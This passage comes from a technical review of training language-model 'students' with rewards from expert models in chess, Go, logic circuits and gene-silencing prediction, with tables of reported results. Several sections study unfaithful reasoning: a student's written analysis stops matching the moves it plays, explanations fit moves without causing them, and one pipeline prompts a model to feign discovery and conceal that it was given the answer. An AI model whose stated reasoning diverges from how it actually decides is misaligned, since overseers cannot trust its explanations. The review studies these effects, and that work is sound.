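is positive, and rarer if it is negative. If two of four rollouts succeed and the step occurs in one success and both failures, the result is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. GRPO then discourages the step, while imitation encourages it.

A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to simplify logic circuits. Fine-tuning first taught it to remove one gate at a time, and GRPO then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens. Four levels of problems needed shortcuts to fit this limit, and each level had 40 test circuits. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. With fine-tuning alone, it rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts.

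The trained model also applied one shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although no training problem had required it. It never used a second, structurally different shortcut on the 11 circuits where the second one would have worked.

These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the starting model almost never gives. But every shortcut combined steps the model already knew. The length limit was also the main reason the problems were out of reach. In the alphabet task, 60% of the training problems had solutions that fit within the limit, so the model could earn rewards from the start. A chess student that can't tell which squares a bishop attacks doesn't have steps like these to combine.

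### How much preparation, and of what kind?

Abdulsalam and colleagues found that knowing the individual steps was not enough. They compared two versions of the pre-training text that contained contractions about equally often. Contractions tended to follow one another in long runs in one version and were more scattered in the other. Reinforcement learning produced far more shortcuts in the model pre-trained on the version with long runs.

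This may help explain why, in Go, a cold start on KataGo's analyses worked much better than one on bare moves, since the analyses also contained likely continuations. Results from the chess models of Shen and colleagues partly support this. Fine-tuning on answers alone led to a higher pass@1 than fine-tuning on written lines of play, but in the larger models the written lines led to a higher pass@16. The study applied reinforcement learning only to the models trained on written lines, so it doesn't show which group would have performed better afterwards.

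Too much fine-tuning can also do harm. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained more than 100 models on three tasks: tracing how a genetic variant leads to disease, choosing drug targets and predicting what proteins do. Each model combined a small general language model with a frozen network that processes data on DNA, gene activity or proteins. The tests included familiar kinds of cases and new ones, such as diseases or species absent from training.

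In the genetic variant task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on familiar cases rose from about 68% after one pass through the fine-tuning data to 90% after 16. Its accuracy on new cases peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell to 68% by the 32nd. Reinforcement learning starting from a well-chosen fine-tuned model improved accuracy on new cases by about five percentage points.

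Fesser and colleagues then fixed the total at eight passes and varied the split between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One to three passes of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning generally did best on new cases, reaching about 78% in the genetic variant task. Fine-tuning alone reached 71% with one language model and 68% with another. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the mixtures. A pass of reinforcement learning takes more computation than a pass of fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which split is best for a fixed computing budget.

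Extra pre-training on general biological text made both later stages more effective, especially for the smaller model and on new cases. The text didn't contain the answers to the tasks, so it presumably helped by teaching vocabulary and background that the later stages would otherwise have had to teach.

When a model already knows the subject, very little preparation may be enough. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to 256 attempts at each problem in a mathematics set. They chose 20 problems that a model rarely solved or narrowly failed to solve, had a stronger model write solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions before reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times.

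Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. Before training, the five models failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts in a combined 538 cases. After training, they solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases where they had previously succeeded.

Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer in the required form. One of the models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts, which is suspiciously low for such a model. Reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% with 256 attempts. This was a larger gain than the new method gave it, so the worked solutions did not help consistently.

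About 1,000 analyses written by o3 did not raise the final level of Hwang and colleagues' chess students. In mathematics, by contrast, twenty worked solutions at a time can show a model how to use what it already knows, though they can't teach it much mathematics. The chess students probably knew too little about chess for such examples to help.

### Why did the chess students stop improving?

Too little exploration was part of the problem, as Zhang and colleagues showed by sampling more widely. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even eight random picks from the list of legal moves would include the best move about a quarter of the time.

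A student also has to recognise when a move that was good in one position will be good in another. If it can't read the board, a position where moving the queen to g7 wins may look the same as one where that move loses the queen. Rewards from the two positions then partly cancel out, however many moves the student samples. The weak results in Hwang and colleagues' tests of chess knowledge fit this account, as does the progress of the student that Dionisopoulos and colleagues first fine-tuned on chess, which learned to play without a list of legal moves.

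Too little computation is harder to rule out. Hwang and colleagues' students each produced 153,600 rollouts, while the shortest runs planned by Shen and colleagues would produce about two million, over 1,000 steps of 256 puzzles. In the alphabet task, the useful shortcuts spread only after thousands of iterations, so a curve that looks flat after 150 steps might have started rising again later.

Longer training on scores may not make up for too little pre-training. Shen and colleagues trained ten versions of the 20-million-parameter chess model, with different amounts of pre-training, for long enough to estimate what share of puzzles each would eventually solve. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and were generally higher for versions with lower pre-training loss. They come from curves fitted while the models were still improving, and cover only one small model, but they suggest that missing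 knowledge limits the final level as well as the speed of learning.

Missing knowledge is therefore probably the main cause of the early stop in chess, with limited exploration contributing. The evidence is stronger in Go, where Ma and colleagues directly compared students with and without a cold start.

The older GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved more than twice as many of the test puzzles as the small students, so these results don't set a limit for general language models as a whole. A student that starts at that level may need little or no cold start. A graded reward would then help mainly by telling good moves apart, which is where the expert's accuracy matters most.

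## Does the student learn the expert's reasons or only its verdicts?

Training on an expert's scores mainly teaches the student which answers score well. Strong amateur Go players who reviewed LoGos's answers accepted 96.5% of its moves but only about 55% of its explanations. Students can learn more than verdicts, but usually from sources other than move scores, such as whole sequences of moves or tasks that directly test a piece of knowledge.

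Five different things might pass from the expert to the student, and the evidence differs for each.

| What might pass across | How to test it in chess |
|---|---|
| Preferences among actions | See whether the student picks good moves |
| Estimates of value | Ask who is winning and by how much |
| Rules of the domain | Ask which moves are legal |
| Explanations | Check whether the stated reasons are true and led to the move |
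| Skill on related tasks | Ask other questions about the board, or play a whole game |

### Moves, rules and values

The chess and Go experiments leave little doubt that students acquire preferences among moves. The best student that Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained also learned to compare moves it had not proposed. When shown five moves and asked for the best or the worst, it was right 31% of the time before reinforcement learning and more than 60% afterwards. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Its training tasks included both questions.

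A student can learn to play more legal moves without getting better at the rules. In the small run that rewarded only the choice of a move, the student that drifted into trivial moves played far fewer illegal moves than before but got worse at listing the legal moves of a given piece. Dionisopoulos and colleagues scored each list by dividing the number of moves it shared with the correct list by the number of distinct moves across both lists. The average score fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Trivial moves are nearly always legal, so the student could avoid illegal ones without working out what each piece can do. Forgetting may also have contributed to the lower score, because the student's fine-tuning had covered only the choice of moves.

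The listing score rose in every run where reinforcement learning included the listing task, in the best case from 0.52 to 0.87. A student can therefore learn rules when it is rewarded on tasks that test them, but rewarding only good moves may teach it just habits that avoid mistakes. A further-trained LoGos failed to recognise atari in Chen and colleagues' paired positions, which fits this pattern.

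There is less evidence about whether students learn to estimate value. A student is unlikely to learn this unless its reward depends on the values it states. Ma and colleagues made part of the reward for LoGos, their Go model, depend on the win rates it stated, but their main results cover its moves and explanations, not its win rates. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained some students on sequences of moves that ended with the change in the engine's evaluation. They suggest that this taught a sense of value, although none of their tests required the student to evaluate a position. The clearest positive result is Bereket and Leskovec's biology student, but it learned its probabilities from laboratory results, not from an expert's estimates.

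### Does the skill carry over to related tasks?

The best chess student of Dionisopoulos and colleagues improved on simple questions about the board that were not in its reinforcement learning. Accuracy on these questions rose in all three large runs, which used 60 or 120 million tokens of fine-tuning and 16,000 reinforcement learning tasks. Nine smaller runs used 15 million tokens and about 8,000 tasks. Accuracy fell in seven of them, stayed the same in one and rose by less than a point in the other. Either the extra fine-tuning or the longer reinforcement learning could explain the difference.

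Learning to choose good moves in one set of positions evidently did not give the student a general command of chess. Its gains were small on tasks further from its training. On 600 checkmate problems with pieces arranged unlike those in normal games, the best student's score rose from 10.7% to 14.8%. A much larger general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, solved 78.3% of them without this training. The student also did badly in full games against o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect they trained it on too few opening positions.

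### Good moves with poor explanations

Ma and colleagues asked several top amateur Go players to judge LoGos's moves and explanations separately. The counts add up to 226 answers:

| Explanation | Correct move | Incorrect move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

About one correct move in six came with a wrong explanation, and more than a quarter came with an ambiguous one. Some of the wrong explanations misused Go's vocabulary, which has more than 600 terms for particular patterns of stones. Many ambiguous explanations were too general to be wrong. For example, almost any sensible move in the opening could be said to establish "strong positional influence".

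The explanation was correct for 56% of the correct moves and 50% of the incorrect ones, but there were only eight incorrect moves, too few to tell whether a correct explanation made a correct move more likely. The reviewers also judged whether each explanation was true of the position, so their judgments don't show whether LoGos used it to choose the move.

### Why does the score leave the reasoning free?

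The expert scores only the move, so training favours an analysis only if it tends to lead to good moves. The target policy from the earlier discussion of the KL penalty shows how strong this effect is. Write z for the analysis, a for the move, and π_ref(a|z) for the starting student's probability of playing a after writing z. Adding up the target probabilities of all rollouts that contain the analysis z gives

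π*(z) ∝ π_ref(z) · Σₐ π_ref(a|z) · exp(r(a)/β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and two versions of a student each write a sound analysis 20% of the time and empty phrases 80% of the time. Each then plays either move A, which scores 0.92, or move D, which scores 0.30. The first version plays A more often after a sound analysis than after empty phrases, while the second plays A half the time regardless of what it has written.

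| Student | Chance of A after sound analysis | Chance of A after empty phrases | Sound analysis before training | Sound analysis in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move depends on the text | 80% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Move ignores the text | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

Both targets play A more than 99% of the time. Even when the analysis affects the move, half of the rollouts in the target contain empty phrases, because an empty analysis followed by A gets the same reward as a sound one. When the move doesn't depend on the text, training makes the moves nearly perfect but leaves the analysis unchanged. In real training, text that doesn't affect the move gets no consistent push in any direction, so it can also drift.

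A trainer could reward the reasoning separately, but a chess engine can't grade prose. A simple program can check whether a move named in the reasoning is legal or a piece stands on a certain square, but it can't easily check the claim that a move "prepares an attack".

### Single moves or whole lines

Fine-tuning partly determines how strongly the move depends on the text. Dionisopoulos and colleagues compared two students that each learned from 60 million tokens. The first student's main data paired positions with only the best move. The second's paired them with the best line, a sequence of four to six moves by both sides followed by the change in the engine's evaluation. Both students also saw smaller amounts of other chess data and then went through the same reinforcement learning.

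| Measure | Trained on best moves | Trained on best lines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, after reinforcement learning | 98% | 93% |
| Average rank of legal moves (1 is best), after | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Moves named in the analysis that were legal, after | 83% | 88% |
| Quality of reasoning out of 10, before | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Quality of reasoning out of 10, after | 2.2 | 5.1 |

The student trained on single moves played slightly better, but its reasoning stopped matching its answers. In one published example, it discusses moving the king to f2 and making the rooks more active, then plays b2b3, which does not appear in its analysis.

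To measure this, Dionisopoulos and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b read 400 answers from each student and grade them from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness. The table shows the average of the three grades. Faithfulness meant that the final answer agreed with the reasoning, and the example above got a 1. Two of the authors also graded random samples without knowing which student had written them. The judge's faithfulness grades had a correlation of 0.68 with one author's and 0.43 with the other's. These correlations are too low to trust the grade of a single answer, but the judge's errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 5.0 to 2.2 across 400 answers.

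The judge did not assess whether statements were true, so the researchers checked this separately. A second language model listed the moves and pieces mentioned in each analysis, and a chess program compared them with the board. In the student trained on single moves, the share of named moves that were legal rose from 48% to 83% during reinforcement learning, but its reasoning grade collapsed as its analysis became less connected to the move it chose.

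The likely explanation is that fine-tuning on bare moves had taught this student to pick a move directly from the position. Reinforcement learning could then improve the move without relying on the text, as in the second row of the worked example. A student that has practised writing out lines can use the text, because each move it writes helps it predict the next. The student with the highest average rank learned from single moves first and lines afterwards, and its reasoning grade stayed near 5.

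Showing the student more of the expert's search did not help. For one of the small runs, a program turned Stockfish's tree of possible moves into English, including the rejected branches and the value of each position. Every statement was correct. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on this text played legal moves 67% of the time with an average rank of 0.53, compared with 93% and 0.71 for a student trained on the same number of tokens, mostly of single moves. It also did worse than a student whose fine-tuning left out the tree-search text.

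The problem seems to be that each token of the tree-search text contained little information about chess. A small model trained on this text soon predicted 71% of the tokens with near certainty, because most of those tokens belonged to stock phrases. The figure was 29% for single moves and 24% for lines.

This result may differ from the one in Go, where templated analyses prepared the student far better than bare moves, because the two comparisons held different things constant. Ma and colleagues used the same positions for both kinds of text, so the analyses gave the student more information about each position. Dionisopoulos and colleagues fixed the number of tokens, so bare moves covered many more positions. Longer text from the expert may therefore be worthwhile only when positions are scarce.

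#### Agreement is weaker than cause

A model's reasoning can match its move without having helped produce it. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested this on 200 endgame puzzles. The model's chosen move was easy to recover from its explanation, but much harder once she removed the phrases that revealed the move. Most of the apparent link between explanation and move therefore came from the explanation naming the move.

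She also replaced explanations with plausible ones written for other puzzles, and the correct move became less probable, so even irrelevant text affected the choice. This is evidence that models don't simply ignore what they write, but text that affects a model's choice doesn't necessarily describe how the model decides. The judge used by Dionisopoulos and colleagues could not have detected this difference, so their "faithful" students may also have written reasons that fitted the move without causing it.

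### Having another model write the reasons

Tang and colleagues tried to supply the missing reasons before reinforcement learning began. For each puzzle, Stockfish found the best line by searching 24 moves deep, counting both players' moves. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then turned that line into four to ten sentences of analysis. Gemini also received the opponent's last move, the puzzle's difficulty and its tactical themes, such as "fork" or "pin".

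Tang and colleagues prompted the explaining model to write as if it were discovering the solution, and never to mention that it had been given the answer. They call this feigned discovery. They wanted the student to learn how to reach a move, and feared that an explanation that openly started from the answer would only justify it. The prompt for the student, C1, included none of the hints, but it listed the pieces and all the legal moves. C1 first learned to imitate the analyses, then received a binary reward for matching Stockfish's move.

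The 900 test puzzles consist of 100 at each level of difficulty and 500 chosen to cover 20 tactical themes. The untrained student solved almost none of them. The table gives the percentage solved at each later stage.

| Puzzles | C1 after fine-tuning | C1 after reinforcement learning | Explaining model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 51 | 65 | 65 | 95 |
| Intermediate | 30 | 39 | 59 | 84 |
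| Advanced | 30 | 39 | 34 | 54 |
| Expert | 26 | 22 | 19 | 31 |
| By theme | 46.2 | 53.6 | 38.0 | 85.2 |
| All | 40.9 | 48.1 | 40.8 | 76.7 |

C1's final score was higher than the explaining model's, which shows that some of what it learned came from Stockfish. But its lead depends on the puzzles chosen by theme. On the 400 puzzles sorted by difficulty, C1 averaged 41% and the explaining model 44%. Tang and colleagues had balanced C1's training data across tactical themes, which probably helped it on the themed puzzles. C1 also used far fewer tokens per answer, averaging 178 compared with 6,418 for the explaining model and 12,193 for GPT-5.

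#### What made the written reasons useful?

The amount of data mattered most. Fine-tuning on 8,000 puzzles gave about 20%, 16,000 gave 29.7% and 39,000 gave 40.9%. At 8,000 puzzles, Tang and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time:

| Fine-tuning data, 8,000 puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 20.1% |
| Several candidate lines instead of the best one | 17.6% |
| No tactical themes in the prompt | 17.3% |
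| No feigned discovery | 16.3% |

Using a stronger explaining model, Gemini 3 Pro, gave 22.8%. With 900 test puzzles and one training run per version, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The benefit of feigned discovery is a little larger than that, so it is probably real, but the result needs to be replicated.

Surprisingly, showing the explaining model several lines made the results worse. Much of the reason for playing a move is that the alternatives fail, and the extra lines showed this. Tang and colleagues consider the alternatives noise because a puzzle has one clearly best move. In ordinary positions, where several moves are reasonable, leaving out the alternatives could be a greater loss.

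Reinforcement learning helped at every level except expert, where the score fell from 26% to 22%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the written analyses do not capture the real logic of the hardest puzzles, so rewarding the final move strengthens little sound reasoning. A separate run of reinforcement learning on only the hardest puzzles raised the overall score by 1.1 points instead of 7.2, which is consistent with their explanation. But the fall at expert level is only four puzzles out of 100, which could easily be chance. Hard puzzles also give the student fewer successes to learn from, even if its reasoning is good.

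Tang and colleagues describe C1's explanations as faithful, but their experiments measure only whether its first move is right. The way they made the training text gives reason to doubt that the explanations are faithful. Stockfish finds its line by examining a huge number of positions, and a few sentences cannot record that search. Another model, which already had the answer, wrote the explanations using reasons a person might give for the same line. C1 therefore learned Stockfish's moves together with the other model's account of why they work, not Stockfish's own reasoning. That account may well be useful to a chess learner.

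### Do experts have reasons that can be taught?

An expert model can pass on its reasons only if it has something like reasons inside it, and chess networks appear to. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the program's internal activity came to correspond to many human chess concepts during training, although its training included no human games.

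Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they took the line AlphaZero preferred and a worse line it had considered, and recorded the network's activity after each move t, written zₜ⁺ for the preferred line and zₜ⁻ for the worse one. They then searched for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values for which

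v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every move t

Such a direction is consistently more active along the plan AlphaZero chose. Keeping the sum small forces most entries of v to zero, which removes irrelevant detail.

Many directions meet this condition by accident, so Schut and colleagues kept only those they could teach to another network. The learner was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to copy the final version's move probabilities in some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed only if training on its positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. On its own, requiring a suitable learner removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed concepts that they could explain as well with human games as with AlphaZero's.

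Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts without having them described in words. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

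Together, the grandmasters went from 25% to 47% correct, with an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen later and come out ahead.

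The study was small and had no comparison group that studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. The standard error they report for the average gain per concept, 0.12 puzzles, looks too small, since these counts imply at least 0.3. The average gain of 0.85 would still be well above zero with the larger error. The result is reasonable evidence that a skilled learner can acquire some of an expert's knowledge, but these learners received whole lines of play and worked out the idea themselves. They would have learned much less from a score for each of their own moves.

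#### Putting concepts into words

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used prompting rather than training to give a language model an expert model's concepts. They used 200,000 positions to find directions in the chess network Leela Chess Zero that correspond to familiar ideas such as king safety and passed pawns. For each move, they measured which concepts changed most and named them in a prompt for GPT-4o, which then wrote a comment on the move.

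Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness was 0.36 for GPT-4o alone, 0.43 when it also received the engine's evaluation, and 0.60 when it received both the evaluation and the concepts. Comments from a human chess forum scored 0.62. The evaluation is the kind of information a reward contains, and it improved the explanations much less than the concepts did. The raters also recorded what kinds of errors each comment contained:

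| Error | GPT-4o | With evaluation | With evaluation and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves or missing pieces | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Wrong about immediate tactics | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Wrong about long-term advantage | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Wrong evaluation of the move or position | 32% | 30% | 34% |

The concepts mainly prevented simple mistakes. About a third of the comments still contained a wrong assessment of the move or the position, even though the prompt included the engine's evaluation.

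A hint also helps only if the model can act on it. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o that a position contained a checkmate in one move, it solved 74% of such puzzles, up from 56% without the hint. The same hint raised the smaller GPT-4o-mini's solve rate from 1.4% to only 3.1%. Training on an expert's concepts would probably need the same kind of preparation as training on its scores.

Some of what an expert model learns may not fit human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a chess network with 270 million parameters in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from the network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy from the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

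#### Reading the expert's internal state

A language model can avoid the bottleneck of words and scores by reading the expert's internal activity directly. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a three-billion-parameter language model to a Leela network in this way. They first trained only the connection, using questions about where the pieces stood, what they could attack and how the board would look up to eight moves later. The combined model, QUEEN, then learned the form of an explanation from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

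Over seven further rounds, QUEEN improved its explanations by analysing the positions after its most promising moves, combining those analyses into an explanation of the original position, and training on the result. Its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 2730 for a typical grandmaster in fast online games. This is far higher than the rating of any student trained only on scores, but QUEEN has a near-superhuman chess network attached whenever it plays.

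A language model acting as judge rated QUEEN's explanations almost as coherent as those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Bhaskar and colleagues otherwise assess the explanations by the strength of QUEEN's moves and its success on tactical puzzles. A model that chose its moves directly from Leela's activity and then wrote a fluent justification could do well on all three measures. Ruling that out would require changing the explanation and checking whether the move changes with it, as Parfenova did.

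## Can a predictive model stand in for laboratory results?

A predictive model can fill gaps in laboratory data but has not yet replaced the laboratory. Istrate and colleagues trained their rbio1 students to answer questions about one type of cell using only a predictor's guesses about it. These students did about as well as one trained on real results from other types of cell, but the predictor had learned from those same results. In a related comparison, a student trained on real data from every cell type raised far fewer false alarms than one trained on a predictor's guesses.

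### Why biology has no cheap checker

Only an experiment can settle whether silencing gene A changes the activity of gene B. Researchers silence A in living cells, measure the activity of thousands of other genes, and compare the results with untreated cells. They count B as affected if the difference in its activity is unlikely to be due to chance. The answer can vary by cell type, so a result from liver cells may not hold in blood cells.

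Humans have about 20,000 genes, so each cell type has about 400 million ordered pairs of genes (A, B). One experiment covers a single A and many Bs, but testing every A could still take 20,000 experiments per cell type.

The only possible answers are yes and no, so a laboratory result scores both, unlike a best-move label in chess, which leaves the other moves unscored. A trainer therefore needs an expert model only for pairs that nobody has tested.

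### Three sources of reward

Istrate and colleagues applied GRPO to the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-3B, with four rollouts per question. A typical training run took ten days on eight GPUs.

The first source of reward was laboratory data. The student earned 1 if its answer matched the experiment and 0 if it didn't. The second was a small neural network that estimated the probability that silencing A changes B. The third was the Gene Ontology, a public database that records what genes do, where in the cell they act and which processes they belong to.

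The database reward required the student to write down relevant facts about the genes, which a program then compared with the database entries. One version counted shared words and phrases, and another measured the fraction of the database's keywords that appeared. A third version used the probability the student assigned to the database's own text. As printed, its formula doesn't depend on the rollout, so all four rollouts would get the same reward and the student would learn nothing from it under GRPO. The trainer presumably calculated the probability with the student's reasoning in context, since this version did change the results. None of the three versions checks whether the final yes or no is right.

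Each rollout could also earn a reward of up to 1 for correct formatting and another of up to 1 for mentioning required terms, such as the gene names. When Istrate and colleagues combined rewards, they normally doubled the one from the main source to give it more weight.

#### One question worked through

Suppose the predictor estimates an 80% chance that silencing AARS in a line of liver cells changes the activity of ATAD2B. Answering yes then earns a reward of 0.8 and answering no earns 0.2, or 1.6 and 0.4 after doubling. In four rollouts, the student answers yes once and no three times, and every rollout earns both bonuses. The table compares this case with a less certain prediction and with a real laboratory result.

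| Source of the reward | Total for yes | Total for no | Advantage of yes | Advantage of no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor, 80% | 3.60 | 2.40 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Predictor, 51% | 3.02 | 2.98 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Laboratory, B changed | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the advantages are identical and the student learns only which answer the expert model scores higher. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative presents rewards proportional to likelihood as the method's main novelty, but in a group like this one they have the same effect as a yes-or-no label from the expert model.

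The size of the probability matters only when the bonuses differ. If the predictor's estimate is 55%, a "yes" answer that omits one of two gene names receives a total reward of 2.6, while a "no" answer that includes both receives 2.9. At 80%, the same two rollouts receive 3.1 and 2.4. A prediction can therefore outweigh a missing name only if it is confident enough. The student does not learn to state probabilities accurately in either case, for the reasons given in the discussion of GRPO.

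### Testing the student on a new cell line

The test used PerturbQA, a benchmark that turns silencing experiments in four human cell lines into yes-or-no questions. A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories keep growing from a common source. Istrate and colleagues fitted the small network to three of the lines, had it predict the results for the fourth, and used those predictions to reward the student. They then tested the student on real results from the fourth line.

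For comparison, another student was trained directly on the laboratory results from the three other lines. The students trained on predictions roughly matched its F1 score (explained below). They found more of the real effects, with a similar rate of false alarms.

One version of the predictor identified each gene by a separate input, with no information about what the gene does. It could only learn how each gene tended to behave in three cell lines and apply that pattern to the fourth. This version worked about as well as one with richer descriptions of the genes, which suggests that much of the success came from effects that the cell lines share. The test is therefore weaker evidence about effects specific to one type of cell, where a new experiment would be most informative.

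#### How many effects did the students find?

Istrate and colleagues give exact scores for a related comparison, in which one student learned from laboratory data on all four lines and another from a predictor. They use two summary measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real effects that a model finds and the share of non-effects that it correctly rejects. F1 combines the share of real effects found, R, with the share of yes answers that are right, P:

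F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The published scores imply that about 14% of the test pairs had a real effect. Out of 1,000 questions, that would be 140 with a real effect and 860 without one. The last two columns are calculated from these counts.

| Model | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Effects found, of 140 | False alarms, of 860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, laboratory data | 0.750 | 0.883 | 116 | 52 |
| Same, with reasoning prompt | 0.786 | 0.907 | 122 | 49 |
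| Student, predictor | 0.669 | 0.855 | 113 | 84 |
| Same, with reasoning prompt | 0.714 | 0.889 | 122 | 81 |
| SUMMER | 0.695 | 0.799 | 88 | 24 |
| GEARS | 0.296 | 0.588 | 25 | 3 |
| Student before training | 0.231 | 0.522 | 74 | 417 |

The reasoning prompt is a sentence, added only during testing, that tells the student to evaluate each step logically. Istrate and colleagues tried several such sentences and report the one that worked best, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new questions.

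The student trained on the predictor's scores found almost as many real effects as the one trained on laboratory data, but it raised about 60% more false alarms. According to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's announcement, the two match when the student reasons step by step. This holds for balanced accuracy (0.889 against 0.883) if only the student trained on the predictor's scores gets the reasoning prompt. When both get it, the student trained on laboratory data scores higher on both summary measures.

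SUMMER prompts a language model with experimental results and facts from biological databases. It missed more effects than the rbio1 students, but its yes answers were much more reliable. About 79% of them were correct, compared with 57% for the student trained on the predictor, without the reasoning prompt. Istrate and colleagues argue that missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm. This is reasonable for a first search, but a laboratory that can run only a few follow-up experiments might prefer SUMMER.

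GEARS, a neural network built to predict the effects of silencing genes, almost always predicts no effect. Outperforming it is a modest achievement. Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford (2026) found in *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors* that simply averaging the measured effects of related genes predicted changes in gene activity better than GEARS did.

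Before training, the three-billion-parameter student performed close to chance. Qwen3-32B, a general model about ten times larger, did almost no better. Training with the rewards evidently gave the students information that general models of this kind could not already infer from the gene names.

### Did the student match the network that taught it?

The published results compare the student with other students, SUMMER and GEARS, but not with the small network that served as its expert. They therefore don't show how much of the expert's accuracy the student kept.

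The student might have performed worse than the small network because it had to learn about thousands of genes from rewards on individual questions. It might also have performed better, since its pre-training text included biology that the network was not trained on, and this knowledge could have corrected some of the network's mistakes.

The student's accuracy relative to the small network matters for deciding whether the training was worthwhile. If the small network is just as accurate, a biologist who only wants predictions could use it directly, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The student would then be useful mainly for answering questions in plain language, and its explanations would need separate testing. Supervised fine-tuning on the network's yes-or-no answers would be another useful comparison, because GRPO already reduces most of the probabilities to such answers.

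### Is it better to combine experts?

Combining laboratory data with a predictor helped when data were scarce. Istrate and colleagues trained several students on one-fifth of the data and tested them without the reasoning prompt:

| Source of the reward | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory data | 0.578 | 0.804 |
| Predictor | 0.588 | 0.792 |
| Both, mixed at random | 0.648 | 0.825 |
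| Predictor, then laboratory data | 0.623 | 0.829 |
| Laboratory data, then predictor | 0.641 | 0.827 |

The three ways of combining the sources are effectively tied, since the standard errors for F1 are between 0.016 and 0.026. Those errors reflect only variation among five sampled sets of answers, so a second training run might differ by more. Each source scored a separate set of questions, so some of the benefit may come from training on more questions, not from having two kinds of expert.

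With one-fifth of the data, the student trained only on laboratory results and the one trained only on the predictor's answers did about equally well. Using all the data raised F1 by 17 points for the laboratory-trained student but by only 8 for the predictor-trained one. Systematic errors in the predictor could explain the difference, since more of its answers would repeat those errors, while more laboratory results add new information about cells. If so, a predictor is most useful early in a project, when there are few measurements.

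A predictive model may even do harm later. In a reading group's recorded discussion of a longer version of the paper, *Chan-Zuckerberg rbio1*, one participant complained that adding other sources to the laboratory data made the results worse.

#### Why the order mattered

The order of training made little difference when both sources were used to judge the answer, but it mattered when one source was the Gene Ontology database. Students did better when they trained on the database before laboratory data or a predictor than when they trained in the opposite order. Training on the database made students answer yes more often, so they identified more real effects but also produced more false positives. Later training on laboratory data reduced the false positives.

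Istrate and colleagues conclude that broad, noisy knowledge should come first and more exact signals later. A simpler explanation for the same advice is that the database reward doesn't check the answer, so a student that finishes with it can lose some of what it learned about which answers are right. Training should therefore end with a reward that measures the skill the trainer wants.

### From genes that work together to genes that affect each other

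The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative also reports that a student improved on silencing questions without being trained on them. The student had learned to say whether two genes were likely to be co-expressed, meaning active in the same cells. The expert was TranscriptFormer, a model trained on 112 million cells from 12 species, according to VentureBeat.

The reading group's discussion describes the score for each pair as pointwise mutual information:

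log [ p(A and B) / (p(A) · p(B)) ]

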